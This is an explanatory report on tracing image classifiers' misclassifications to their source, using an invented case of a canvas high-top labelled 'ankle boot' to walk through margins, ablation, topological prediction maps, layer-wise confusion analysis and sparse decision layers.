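# Tracing the misclassifications of image-recognition networks to their source with visualisation tools

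## How does an image classifier reach a label, and what would count as the origin of an error?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which pass the picture through successive layers of arithmetic. Training sets the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, by adjusting them in small steps until the network correctly labels most of a large set of labelled pictures. A trained network still gets some pictures wrong, including some that a person would find easy, and its accuracy score shows how often this happens but not why. Tracing a misclassification means working backwards from the wrong label to whatever produced it. Researchers do this with visualisation and interpretability tools, which turn the network's internal numbers into heat maps, synthetic images and graphs that a person can inspect.

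The example used throughout is an invented picture of a canvas high-top, a sneaker whose fabric rises over the ankle. Its label in the dataset is "sneaker", but the network classifies it as "ankle boot". *Human-in-the-loop model explanation via verbatim boundary identification in generated neighborhoods* (2021) describes a similar error, in which a network classified a sandal as an ankle boot. This seems baffling until one knows that some sandals are boot-shaped.

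### The footwear classes

The class names in the invented case come from Fashion-MNIST, a standard test collection. In *Fashion-MNIST*, Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) describe how they built it from 70,000 product photographs from the online retailer Zalando, which they shrank to 28 by 28 pixels and converted to grey. Three of its ten classes are footwear: sandal, sneaker and ankle boot. The labels are Zalando's "silhouette codes", which its fashion experts assign by hand and a separate team reviews. Each product gets exactly one code, so whether a high-top is labelled a sneaker or an ankle boot depends on how Zalando defines those classes. Shrinking the photographs probably removes most of the difference between canvas and leather, leaving much of the information in the shoe's outline.

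Networks classify footwear fairly well. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed (2026) trained a large convolutional network that correctly labelled 974 of 1,000 ankle boots and 914 of 1,000 sneakers, but it was much less accurate on shirts. *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (2019) reports that a network confused sandals, sneakers and ankle boots with one another, and takes this as a sign that it had picked out shoe-like features common to all three. That is a reasonable guess, but a table of confusions cannot show which features those were.

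In *Relevant Irrelevance*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024) came closer to an answer by studying a small four-layer network that only separated ankle boots from sneakers, with 96.7% accuracy. They trained a second network to redraw a shoe with either the smallest change that would flip the label or the largest change that would leave both the label and the classifier's certainty the same. In their example pictures, the label flipped when the second network added or removed a boot shaft, the part that rises above the ankle. The colour of the shoe and the width of the shaft could change freely. If the network in the invented case works in a similar way, it would be likely to mistake a high-top sneaker for a boot.

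ImageNet, which much of the research in later sections uses, contains about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes and divides footwear differently. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) grouped classes that an untrained person might confuse, and their footwear group contains clog, cowboy boot, loafer, running shoe and sandal. ImageNet has no "sneaker" or "ankle boot" class, so a network trained on it can only give a canvas high-top the label of a similar class. Peychev and colleagues would classify this as an "out-of-vocabulary" error and treat it as minor.

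### From pixels to a label in a convolutional network

A network receives the picture of the high-top as a grid of numbers, with one number per pixel if the picture is grey and three if it is in colour. The first layer of a convolutional network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture. At each position, it multiplies the pixel values under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. It then applies a non-linear function, which in many networks sets negative sums to zero. The result is called an activation. Applying one filter at every position produces a map of activations called a channel, and a layer has many channels, each with its own filter.

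The next layer repeats the operation on those channels instead of on the pixels. Some layers also pool activations, replacing each small block of neighbouring values with its maximum or average, which shrinks the maps. An activation deep in the network therefore depends on a much larger patch of the picture than one near the start. Early channels may respond to an edge or a patch of weave, and later ones to something like a row of eyelets. The property of images that a channel responds to is called a feature. Single channels often respond to several unrelated things, so *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) uses the list of all channel activations at one position in the picture as its unit of analysis. A feature can then correspond to a direction in the space of those activations, which is a particular mixture of channels.

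After the last convolutional layer, many networks average each channel over all positions. What remains is one number per channel, and this list is the embedding, the network's summary of the picture. The final layer turns the embedding into one score per class, the logit. With *h*ₖ for the *k*-th entry of the embedding, the logit of class *c* is

*z*(*c*) = *b*(*c*) + Σₖ *w*(*c*, *k*) · *h*ₖ

where *w*(*c*, *k*) is the weight that carries entry *k* to class *c*, and *b*(*c*) is a constant. A function called softmax then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

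*p*(*c*) = exp *z*(*c*) / Σⱼ exp *z*(*j*)

The class with the largest value becomes the label. Networks often assign high values to wrong answers, as Ruijs and colleagues found for their more accurate network, so the common practice of reading these values as probabilities can be misleading. A network that gives "ankle boot" a softmax value of 0.95 may be right fewer than 95 times in 100 on such pictures.

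### What differs in a vision transformer

The other common design, the vision transformer, uses no sliding filters. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) describe it in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, which applies the transformer, an architecture from language processing, to pictures with few changes. The model cuts a picture into square patches, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16. It converts each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector that marks the patch's position. The sequence also includes one extra vector, the class token, which does not correspond to any patch.

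Two kinds of component then alternate. Attention lets each vector take in information from all the others, in proportions that the network computes afresh for each picture. Between the attention steps a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each vector on its own. Neither component overwrites what was there before. Each adds its output to the vector it has read, so that a running sum, the residual stream, passes from the bottom of the network to the top. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, write one step of it as

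*r*(next) = *r*(now) + outputs of the attention heads + outputs of the MLPs

where the heads are the parallel units that make up an attention step. At the end, the vector at the class token does the work of the embedding, and a final layer reads the logits off it.

Because the final vector is a sum, we can measure how much each component added to it. But location is a less reliable guide to which pixels an activation came from than it is in a convolutional network. There, each filter takes input only from a neighbourhood, so an activation at the ankle of the shoe comes from the pixels around the ankle. Attention is global from the first layer, so the vector that started at the toe may soon carry information about the ankle.

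### Why boot rather than sneaker?

When a network mislabels a sneaker as "ankle boot", many of the features that raised the ankle boot logit don't explain the error. A feature that responds to soles, for example, probably raises that logit, but it may raise the sneaker logit just as much. In that case, it helps explain why the output was not "trouser" but did not contribute to the mistake.

The quantity that isolates the mistake is the margin, the logit of the wrong label minus the logit of the right one:

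*m* = *z*(ankle boot) − *z*(sneaker)

The margin *m* is positive when the ankle boot logit is higher than the sneaker logit. Dividing the two softmax probabilities cancels their shared denominator, so *p*(ankle boot) / *p*(sneaker) = exp(*m*). Each extra unit of margin multiplies that ratio by about 2.7, regardless of the scores for the other eight classes. Raising both logits equally leaves the margin unchanged. Both logits are weighted sums over the same embedding, so the margin is too, and it can be divided among the entries of the embedding. The section on the last layer does this with numbers.

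In this sense, explaining an error always means comparing two classes. Mertes and colleagues connect their label-flipping pictures with the everyday question "Why not ...?", which people tend to answer by describing what would have had to be different. In the study of the boot-shaped sandal, software similarly generated a series of pictures around the misclassified one and showed where the network's label changed from sandal to ankle boot, so that a person could compare the shoes on either side of that change. The rival class has to suit the case. If a network labels a high-top sneaker "ankle boot" and its runner-up is "sandal", the relevant margin is the one over "sneaker", the correct class, rather than the one over "sandal".

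### Four things that "origin" can mean

People tracing an error may be looking for different things. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that three research communities have each built methods for attributing a network's behaviour, one to parts of the input, another to training examples and a third to internal components. They argue that the methods share a few techniques, such as removing something and measuring the change, and differ mainly in what they remove. For tracing errors, it helps to split the internal components further into single features and the routes between them, much as Kim and colleagues separate what a network encodes from how its layers assemble it. The high-top's wrong label then has four candidate origins: parts of the input, training examples, single features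 and the routes between features.

The origin of an error may be a region of the image, such as the band of canvas above the ankle in a photo of a shoe. Attribution maps are used to find such regions. They score each part of the image by its estimated effect on an output, but they do not show which property of a region mattered. In this example, the same pixels contain the shoe's height, laces and fabric.

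A more specific answer is an internal feature (a channel or a direction in activation space) that responds to shafts and has a larger weight for "ankle boot" than for "sneaker". Finding it requires the activations and weights of the last layers. Researchers separately determine what it responds to by collecting the images that activate it most or synthesising new ones that do so.

Explaining how the network came to detect a shaft on a sneaker requires tracing a path through its layers, from edges and textures to the feature that gave the wrong label the higher score. The tools that trace this path produce graphs. Żukowska and colleagues define a circuit as a subset of the connections between a network's components, and look for a small subset that is enough on its own to preserve the behaviour being studied.

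An error may also originate outside the network, in the training data or the labels. For example, nearly all the sneakers in the training set may have been low-cut, or someone may have labelled similar high-tops as boots. The most direct way to test the influence of a single training picture is to leave it out, retrain the network and compare the outputs. Doing this for every training picture in Fashion-MNIST would take 60,000 trainings, so most practical methods approximate the result. Faulty labels need a different check, because the network may have been right. Peychev and colleagues cite an expert panel that reviewed 676 apparent mistakes by two leading ImageNet models and found that in 298 the model's answer was correct, the case was ambiguous or the original label was wrong. They also estimate that up to 60% of a model's errors on ImageNet arise because a picture shows several things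 and the dataset lists only one.

All four answers can be true of the same high-top, but they suggest different repairs. A wrong label calls for a correction to the dataset, while a shortage of high-tops calls for more pictures of them. Neither fault is visible in a heat map.

### Present during an error, or causing it

Many features will be active when the network processes the high-top, but most will have little effect on the outcome. A channel that responds to laces may fire strongly without changing the margin between the two classes, if its weights to both are equal. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), which uses a language model as its example, states that activation alone does not establish a causal contribution, and that a causal claim requires intervening on the feature and measuring what changes. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse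 Autoencoders* (2025) applies the same requirement to vision models and compares the procedure to gene knockout experiments, in which geneticists disable a gene to learn what it does.

The usual intervention is ablation, which removes an activation or replaces it with a neutral value, such as zero or its average, and then runs the rest of the network as before. If the margin falls, the activation helped produce the error.

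The same distinction between presence and cause applies one step earlier, between the picture and the feature. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied features of vision transformers, which researchers usually interpret by looking at the patches where the feature is most active. Because attention mixes information across the whole picture, a feature is often active at patches that don't cause it to fire. Han and colleagues traced which patches caused one feature to fire and found that it needed eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth. They describe it as a "roaring face" feature, although it had looked like a detector for open mouths.

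Earlier work on convolutional networks shows that the apparent effect of an ablation depends on what is measured. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) gave each unit a selectivity score, from 0 for a unit equally active on all classes to 1 for a unit active on only one, and compared the scores with the effect of ablating the units. Selectivity was a poor predictor of a unit's importance for overall accuracy. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) then examined classes one at a time, in a network with 365 of them. Removing a single unit barely changed overall accuracy but greatly reduced accuracy on a few classes, and for those classes selectivity predicted importance fairly well. An average over hundreds of classes can hide the effect that matters when tracing a single confusion, which is a good reason to measure the margin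 on the pictures concerned.

A null result is harder to interpret. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warns that ablating single units can mislead because units are redundant. Two channels in the invented network might both respond to shafts, and either could keep the margin positive if the other were removed. An investigator who tested them one at a time might wrongly conclude that neither contributed to the error.

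## Where in a collection of images does the network confuse two classes?

An investigation usually begins with the whole collection, to find which classes the network confuses and on which images. A single misclassified photograph may be an oddity, but if the network makes the same mistake on dozens of photographs of similar shoes, the errors probably share a cause, and having a group of examples makes that cause easier to find.

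### The confusion matrix

The standard tool for finding which classes a network confuses is the confusion matrix, a table with one row for each true class and one column for each label the network can give. Each cell counts the images of the row's class that received the column's label, so correct answers lie on the diagonal. For the Fashion-MNIST network of Ruijs and colleagues, the sneaker row has 86 errors divided among nine cells. Sneakers mistaken for ankle boots, like the high-top, are counted in the ankle boot column of that row. Ankle boots mistaken for sneakers are counted in a separate cell, and the two kinds of error can differ in number and cause.

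A confusion matrix counts the misclassified images but doesn't show what they look like. Forty sneakers in the ankle boot cell could be forty canvas high-tops or forty shoes with nothing in common. The matrix also hides near misses, because a sneaker that the network classified correctly by a narrow margin adds one to the diagonal, just like a sneaker it classified correctly by a wide margin. Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen (2025) similarly argue in *ChannelExplorer* that a model can be accurate while its confidence is low or its activations for two classes largely overlap, and that a table of final labels shows neither problem.

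The matrix also counts errors against the dataset's labels, even where those labels are wrong. If someone labelled an ankle boot "sneaker" by mistake, the matrix counts the prediction "ankle boot" as an error, and counts "sneaker" as correct if the network has learned to repeat the faulty label. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the matrix has a million cells, far too many to read one by one.

### Turning predictions into a map

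*Topological structure of complex predictions* (Liu, Dey and Gleich, 2022), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, describes a method that keeps the individual images visible. The method, graph-based topological data analysis (GTDA), sorts a collection into small overlapping groups of images with similar predictions and draws the groups as a graph called the Reeb network. It uses topology, the branch of mathematics that studies how the parts of a shape connect.

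For every image, the procedure needs the classifier's embedding and list of class probabilities. It first uses the embeddings to build a graph that links each image to its nearest neighbours. For photographs, Liu and colleagues took 2,048-entry embeddings from ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, compressed them to 128 numbers and linked each image to the five whose embeddings pointed in the most similar direction. Linked images are therefore similar by the network's measure, which may differ from a person's.

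The class probabilities then serve as what topologists call lenses, numerical scales along which to sort the images. With ten classes there are ten lenses, one of which is the probability of "ankle boot". Before sorting, the procedure smooths each lens over the graph, so that values don't jump sharply between neighbours. One smoothing step is

*P*(next) = (1 − α) · *P*(original) + α · (average of *P*(now) over the image's neighbours)

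and Liu and colleagues set α to 0.5 throughout. Suppose a shoe has an ankle boot probability of 0.74 and its neighbours average 0.30. One step moves the shoe to 0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.52. For photographs they took ten such steps, then rescaled each lens to run from 0 to 1.

The procedure then splits the images by picking the lens on which they differ most, cutting its range into two equal halves and extending the lower half slightly so that the two overlap. If the ankle boot lens runs from 0 to 1 and the overlap is 10%, the lower half grows from a length of 0.5 to 0.55, so the bins are 0 to 0.55 and 0.5 to 1. A shoe at 0.52 falls into both, so it later links the two groups on the map. The 10% setting comes from a small demonstration. With the 1% that Liu and colleagues used for photographs, the lower bin would end at 0.505 and the same shoe would belong only to the upper one.

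Within each bin, the procedure keeps only the graph links between images in that bin and groups the images into connected components, sets in which every image can be reached from every other along those links. Canvas high-tops and rubber boots with the same ankle boot probability may therefore share a bin but end up in different groups, if the network's embeddings place them far apart. The procedure then treats each group as a new collection, finds the lens that varies most within it and splits again. In the photograph runs, it stopped splitting a group once the group had 25 images or fewer, or no lens varied by more than 0.001.

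This leaves many tiny fragments, so two merging steps follow. Groups of five images or fewer join a neighbouring group with similar lens values. Each remaining group becomes a node of the Reeb network, and two nodes are linked if they share an image. Extra links then connect small, disconnected clusters of nodes to their closest neighbours.

Each node appears as a pie chart. Its size shows the number of images, and its slices show the labels that the network predicted for them. A map of the footwear in Fashion-MNIST would probably have large areas where the network predicted only sneaker or only ankle boot, with a few mixed nodes where those areas meet. An investigator could open the mixed nodes to see whether many of the images are high-tops.

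Liu and colleagues developed this method from an older algorithm called Mapper, which divides every lens into a fixed number of bins and combines them into a grid. With ten lenses and ten bins each, the grid has ten billion cells, nearly all empty. When they ran Mapper on the same photographs, about 28% of the images ended up in tiny fragments or were discarded as noise. Their method avoids the empty cells by splitting only along the lens that varies most.

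The map depends on eight settings that a person has to choose, of which the maximum group size and the amount of overlap matter most. If either is too large, different classes merge and some areas become too big to draw. Liu and colleagues adjusted these settings by looking at the result, and they describe automatic selection as an open problem. In one dataset, the same confusions remained visible when they varied the overlap between 0.5% and 1.5%, which suggests that the overall pattern doesn't depend on one exact value.

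### When the classes themselves overlap

That dataset contained nearly 40,000 electronics products from Amazon. The classifier was a graph neural network, which uses each item's own data (here, words from a product's reviews) and its links to other items (here, products that people bought or viewed together). On the map, "Routers" mixed with "Networking Products", and "Data Storage" with "Computer Components". Examining the products showed that the labels overlapped. A router is a networking product, and an internal hard drive is a computer component, but the dataset allowed only one label for each. A second, more advanced network mixed the same classes.

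Liu and colleagues concluded that a better algorithm was unlikely to help much and that the labels needed to be improved. A node that mixes sneakers and ankle boots could likewise result from Zalando's class definitions, in which case every network trained on them would have the same problem.

### Estimating errors without knowing the answers

Looking through mixed nodes by hand is slow, so Liu and colleagues also devised a score to flag suspicious predictions, using the known labels of the training images. The method first expands the Reeb network back into a graph of individual images, keeping the links inside each group and the extra links from the merging step. Each training image starts with a weight of one on its own label. Over ten or twenty steps, a random walk spreads this weight along the links, returning part of it to the starting labels each time. An image's estimated error is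 one minus the share of its accumulated weight that falls on the label the network predicted.

If the network labels a shoe "ankle boot" and the walk assigns it 80% "sneaker" and 20% "ankle boot", the estimated error is 0.8. The calculation does not use the shoe's own true label, so it also works on images that nobody has labelled.

The score reached an AUC of 0.95 on the Swiss roll, a synthetic dataset of 1,000 points along a rolled-up strip, cut into three classes. AUC (area under the curve) is here the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets a higher estimated error than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The simplest alternative, one minus the probability the network gave to its own answer, reached 0.87. These figures come from a toy problem and a small graph neural network, so they are weak evidence of how well the score would find misclassified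 photographs. The gap was wider on real data about variants of the human gene BRCA1, where the classifier had to separate harmful variants from the rest. There the score reached 0.90 and the alternative 0.66.

The score assumes that an image's neighbours are a good guide to its label, but the network's own embeddings largely determine which images are its neighbours. A network that responds strongly to tall shafts might place a canvas high-top deep among real boots. All the training images around it would then be labelled "ankle boot", and its estimated error would be close to zero. The method should work best on confusions near the border between two classes, where an image has neighbours with both labels.

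### Finding faulty labels in chest X-rays

The same score can also help find labelling errors in the dataset. If an image's neighbours support the network's prediction but the dataset's label contradicts it, the label may be wrong. Liu and colleagues tried this on a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, labelled by software that searched radiologists' reports for the names of diseases. In earlier work, experienced radiologists had relabelled 810 of the test images, and their labels showed that the dataset had wrongly classified 222 of them as normal or abnormal.

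The method flagged 265 of the 810 images as mislabelled. About half of the flags (138) were correct, and they covered 62% of the faulty labels. A random choice of 265 images would have included about 73 faulty labels. The method's AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.60 for a method based only on the network's confidence. This is accurate enough to help decide which X-rays an expert should check first, but not to correct labels without that check. The Swiss roll test was a different task, so the drop from 0.95 to 0.75 doesn't measure how much worse the error estimate performs on real images.

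### A map of ImageNet

To test the method at scale, Liu and colleagues mapped all of ImageNet's 1.3 million training and validation images. They combined the predictions of ResNet-50 with those of AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, which gave 2,000 lenses. Building the Reeb network took 7.24 hours on a server with 128 processor cores, plus about 50 minutes to compute predictions and prepare the graph. The result had 63,239 nodes in 3,395 separate pieces, the largest with 169 nodes, so a person could view any piece on one screen.

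Plotting the predictions of AlexNet and ResNet-50 on the same map showed where ResNet-50, the newer network, had improved. AlexNet generally recognised a screwdriver only when both handle and tip were clearly visible, while ResNet-50 stayed accurate when part of the tool was missing or a person was using it. A second map, comparing ResNet-50 with the more accurate network VOLO, showed that ResNet-50 often answered "chain" for photographs labelled "hook" that contained both objects. Judging from the photographs, the network may have been naming the other object in the picture. A confusion matrix would have shown only how many hooks were classified as chains.

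### The cars labelled "cassette player"

The best-known result concerns Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes that are easy to tell apart, including "gas pump", "garbage truck" and "cassette player". Liu and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and retrained its last layer on these ten classes. They noticed seven images with the dataset label "cassette player" in the gas pump area of the map, and all seven showed cars. Their position makes sense because photographs of petrol stations often include cars.

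Accounts of this case differ on whether the network or the dataset was wrong. According to *The mind’s eye of a neural network system*, the Purdue University press release that brought the work to wider attention, a neural network repeatedly mislabelled cars as cassette players because the pictures came from online sales listings with tags for the cars' stereos. According to the preprint, the error is in the dataset, where the cars are labelled as cassette players. The preprint mentions the sales listings only in a footnote, as a conjecture about how the labels came to be wrong.

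Liu and colleagues retrained the last layer 100 times and found that, on average, only 1.3 of the seven images counted as errors. The networks therefore gave the other five or six cars the dataset's own label, "cassette player". They did mislabel those cars, but in agreement with the dataset, probably because some or all of the seven images were in the training set. Imagenette has no class for cars, so the networks couldn't have labelled any of them correctly, and the press release's example of a picture labelled both "car" and "cassette player" can't describe a choice between two Imagenette classes.

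The map was also useful because someone who checked only the network's errors would have seen one or two of the seven cars, and might have attributed them to chance. On the map, all seven sat close together among pictures of another class. After retraining, all seven met the researchers' criteria for a visible cluster in 74 of the 100 runs, and six of them did in another 22. None of 10,000 random groups of seven images met the same criteria. This shows that the cluster is stable and unusual. But because the criteria describe a cluster the researchers had already found, the test doesn't show how often someone who didn't already know about the cars would notice them.

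The map was also faster than influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affected a prediction. Both methods picked out confusing "cassette player" images, but on Imagenette influence functions took almost four hours and the map took about a minute. The map also showed which other class each odd image resembled.

The pair of classes in this report's footwear example comes from the press release, which opens with the difficulty of tracing errors "like confusing a Converse high-top with an ankle boot" and later lists apparel among the kinds of data in which the team found networks making mistakes. The preprint covers the Swiss roll, Amazon electronics, Imagenette, ImageNet, BRCA1 and chest X-rays, but not apparel. According to the preprint, the online demonstrations show the maps from its first four figures, none of which involves clothing or shoes. The high-top example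 is best read as an illustration of the kind of error the tool is meant to trace, rather than as a published result.

### At which layer do two classes separate?

A Reeb network describes the end of the computation, but the confusion may have arisen much earlier. Or the network may have distinguished the two classes halfway through and then stopped distinguishing them in later layers. Finding out requires something like a confusion matrix for the hidden layers, which don't output labels.

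Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) get around this in *The Confusion is Real* with GRAPHIC, a method that trains a linear classifier on the activations of a hidden layer. The classifier uses the same arithmetic as a network's last layer. It succeeds if the classes are already linearly separable at the hidden layer, meaning that flat boundaries in activation space can divide them. Fröhlich and colleagues then run the classifier on images it has not seen and count how often it mistakes each class for another. They repeat this for several layers and several stages of training, which gives a series of confusion matrices.

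These small classifiers are trained on two sets of labels, the true ones and those the full network eventually predicts. Training with the true labels tests whether a layer has the information to separate the classes, while using the predicted labels ties the result to the network's behaviour, including its mistakes.

GRAPHIC then treats each matrix as a graph with one node per class. The weight of the arrow from "sneaker" to "ankle boot" is the share of sneakers that the small classifier labels as ankle boots. Fröhlich and colleagues analyse these graphs with two standard methods from the study of social and biological networks. The first measures whether classes that people would group together, such as natural or man-made things, are mainly confused with each other. The second searches for communities without using predefined groups. It looks for the division of classes that most increases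 the confusion inside groups relative to the amount expected if the same totals were spread at random.

They applied this to a convolutional network and a vision transformer on two image datasets. Early in training, most wrong answers fell into a few classes, and the order of the training images partly determined which ones. Later, the classes formed groups such as animals and trees, and confusion between groups declined. Some of the remaining confusions pointed to peculiarities of the data. One was between "flatfish" and "man", presumably because people are often photographed with their catch. Another analysis indicated that the network was using seasonal colours to tell tree species apart, which more varied photographs might correct. A study with human participants supported the finding that some labels were ambiguous.

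Classes became steadily easier to separate with a linear classifier through the layers of the convolutional network, but harder to separate across some of the transformer's early blocks. The layer where two classes look most mixed is therefore not necessarily the layer that caused the error.

If a linear classifier can separate sneakers from boots at the third layer, that layer contains information that distinguishes them, but the later layers may not use it. If the classifier fails, the information may still be there in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

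### Following individual images and channels

GRAPHIC works with classes, so it averages the high-top with all the other sneakers. ChannelExplorer, an interactive program, keeps the images separate. It shows each layer of the network as a box in a diagram, and opening a box shows summaries of that layer's channels for the images the user has chosen.

One view is a scatterplot that places images with similar activations close together. In an example with seven images from five classes, the points for different kinds of shark overlapped, which Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues call inter-class confusion. The images of dogs formed more than one cluster, which they call intra-class confusion. With footwear, high-tops might overlap with boots, or the class "sneaker" might split into two clusters, one of high-tops and one of low-cut shoes.

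Scatterplots of this kind can mislead because they reduce hundreds of dimensions to two. Liu and colleagues found on their gene data that UMAP, a popular technique for making such plots, preserved known groups better in ten dimensions than in two, but ten dimensions can't be plotted in a form people can read. ChannelExplorer's second view avoids this reduction by comparing images in pairs. It uses Jaccard similarity, which is the number of channels both images activate divided by the number that at least one of them activates. If two images of shoes each activate 20 channels and share 15 of them, they activate 25 different channels in total, so their similarity is 15/25, or 0.6.

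The third view is a heat map with channels along one side and images along the other. It can show channels that respond only to certain classes, such as one that Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues associate with dogs' eyes. A user who has found the layer where high-tops and boots overlap can use the heat map to look for channels that respond to both.

High similarity between two classes in an early layer is usually not a concern. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues observe that the early layers of many large modern networks don't sort images into classes at all, and a sneaker and a boot share many basic features. Overlap is more worth investigating in the later layers, where the network has separated most other pairs of classes.

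### Comparing classes instead of images

A tool can also look for confusable classes without examining errors. DeepInspect, a testing tool from 2020, recorded how often each of a network's units became active for each class, and reported two classes as likely to be confused if these frequencies were similar. It was an early attempt to predict class-level confusion from a network's internal activity. It doesn't require a true label for every test image, since the network's own predictions can define the classes.

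Similarity Depth, from 2025, instead compares classes by their weights in the last layer. A class's logit is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries plus a constant, so if "sneaker" and "ankle boot" have nearly the same weight for every entry, their logits will be nearly equal for most images, apart from a constant, and small differences between shoes will decide the label. Because this comparison needs no images, it takes little compute but can't show which sneakers are at risk of being misclassified.

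### What the position of an image leaves open

Suppose that a Reeb network of the footwear images has a mixed node containing canvas high-tops and short boots, and that GRAPHIC and ChannelExplorer show the two classes overlapping until the last few layers. The investigator now knows which shoes to study and roughly where in the image-recognition network to look. A high-top could still have been grouped with the boots because of its shaft, its dark colour or its position in the photograph. Two image-recognition networks that relied on different features could produce the same Reeb network, since it is built only from their final embeddings and probabilities.

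According to Purdue University, the tool deliberately shows relationships across a whole database rather than the path of any one image through the network. A person can look at the pictures in a mixed node and guess what they have in common, but the network may have used other features. Testing the guess requires examining the numbers that produced the label for one of the confused images.

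## Which weighted activations in the last layer tipped the decision?

Each logit is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, so the last layer is the easiest part of the network to audit. An investigator can calculate exactly how much each feature added to the margin of "ankle boot" over "sneaker".

### Dividing the margin among features

Writing out the two logits in full and subtracting one from the other gives

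*m* = Σₖ [*w*(boot, *k*) − *w*(sneaker, *k*)] · *h*ₖ + *b*(boot) − *b*(sneaker)

Each term of the sum is one feature's activation multiplied by the difference between its two weights, which gives that feature's contribution to the margin. The bias difference at the end is the same for every image, so it can't explain why the network misclassified one shoe and not another. The formula is exact whenever the last layer is linear, as it is in most convolutional networks and vision transformers.

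In the invented case, suppose that the high-top activates only four features, that we know what each responds to, and that all the biases are zero. The other eight classes have much lower logits.

| Feature | Activation | Boot weight | Sneaker weight | Added to boot logit | Added to sneaker logit | Contribution to margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High shaft | 2.0 | 1.4 | −0.3 | 2.80 | −0.60 | +3.40 |
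| White toe cap | 1.2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.60 | 1.80 | −2.40 |
| Laces | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.90 | −0.60 |
| Dark surface | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.48 | −0.08 | +0.56 |
| Total | | | | 2.98 | 2.02 | +0.96 |

The activations contributed +3.96 in favour of "ankle boot" and −3.00 against it, leaving a margin of 0.96, which makes its softmax value about 2.6 times that of "sneaker". *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) gives a similar example from a language model, in which the final layer added only 0.7 to the margin between two outputs because other features cancelled most of the 3.5 added by features related to verifying and checking.

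Setting the shaft activation to zero removes its 3.40 from the margin, which becomes −2.44, and the label changes to "sneaker". Setting the dark surface to zero leaves a margin of 0.40, and the label stays wrong. Removing a feature reverses the order of the two classes only if its contribution is larger than the margin. No weights follow the last layer, so the investigator can calculate the new margins from the table without running the network again.

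The dark surface can still matter. On a similar shoe with a shaft activation of 1.6, the margin would be only 0.28, and removing the dark surface would correct the label. The toe cap could also have changed the outcome. If its activation had been above 1.68 instead of 1.2, the network would have labelled the shoe "sneaker" despite the shaft.

### Why a single logit can mislead

The laces add 0.90 to the sneaker logit and only 0.30 to the boot logit, so they reduce the boot's margin over the sneaker by 0.60. The boot logit alone would make them look like evidence for a boot.

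The contributions to a single logit can also change without affecting the network's output. For example, adding 2 to the lace weight of all ten classes raises every logit for this shoe by 2 × 1.5 = 3, and softmax cancels the change. The boot logit is now 5.98, of which the laces supply 3.30 and the shaft 2.80, so the laces look like the main reason for the label. But the margin is still 0.96, and the laces still contribute −0.60 to it. In general, adding the same list of numbers, one per feature, to every class's weights changes the contributions to each logit but leaves the probabilities the same for every image.

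Many heat maps use the gradient of a single logit, which measures how quickly that logit changes as the input changes. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows that adding the same function of the image to all the logits can change their gradients arbitrarily without affecting the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) gives an example in which a convolutional network was altered so that its logits depended strongly on the units in one corner of its final pooling layer, but its softmax outputs did not change.

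Both are deliberate constructions, and the 2020 paper notes that logit gradients in ordinary networks tend to show meaningful structure. A single-logit explanation may therefore be reasonable, but the network's output depends only on how the logits of different classes compare.

### Sparse decision layers

For ResNet-50, the margin is a sum of 2,048 terms, too many to inspect one by one. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, dealt with this by replacing the last layer with one in which most weights are zero. They kept the rest of the trained network, rescaled each feature to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, and fitted a new linear classifier to the result. The fitting minimised the prediction error plus a penalty called the elastic net:

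λ · [(1 − α) · ½ Σ *w*² + α · Σ |*w*|]

Penalising the absolute values of the weights sets many of them to exactly zero, while penalising their squares shrinks large ones. A very large λ sets every weight to zero, and lowering it step by step produces a series of increasingly dense classifiers. Wong and colleagues chose the sparsest one whose accuracy was within 5% of the best. On ImageNet, about 20 features per class were enough for an accurate classifier.

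Replacing the original dense layer with a sparse one lowered accuracy only from 74.0% to 72.2%. When Wong and colleagues restricted each layer to the ten features with the largest weights for each class, accuracy was 58.5% with the dense layer and 69.8% with the sparse one. The few features that people were likely to inspect therefore accounted for most of the sparse network's behaviour. Listing the top features of a dense layer can leave out much of what determines its answers.

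The sparse layer was also easier for people to predict. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw visualisations of five features that the network used for an unnamed class, then chose which of three images best matched those features. They picked the image with the highest probability for that class 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one; chance was 33%.

To explain errors, Wong and colleagues ranked features by their contribution to the margin, as in the footwear table. They found that setting a single feature to zero corrected over 30% of the sparse layer's errors on ImageNet. In a more detailed study of a "robust" network, trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its images, it corrected 26% of errors, or 5,673 images. The high-top would be among the errors corrected this way. Most errors were not, so an investigator should expect several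 features behind a typical mistake.

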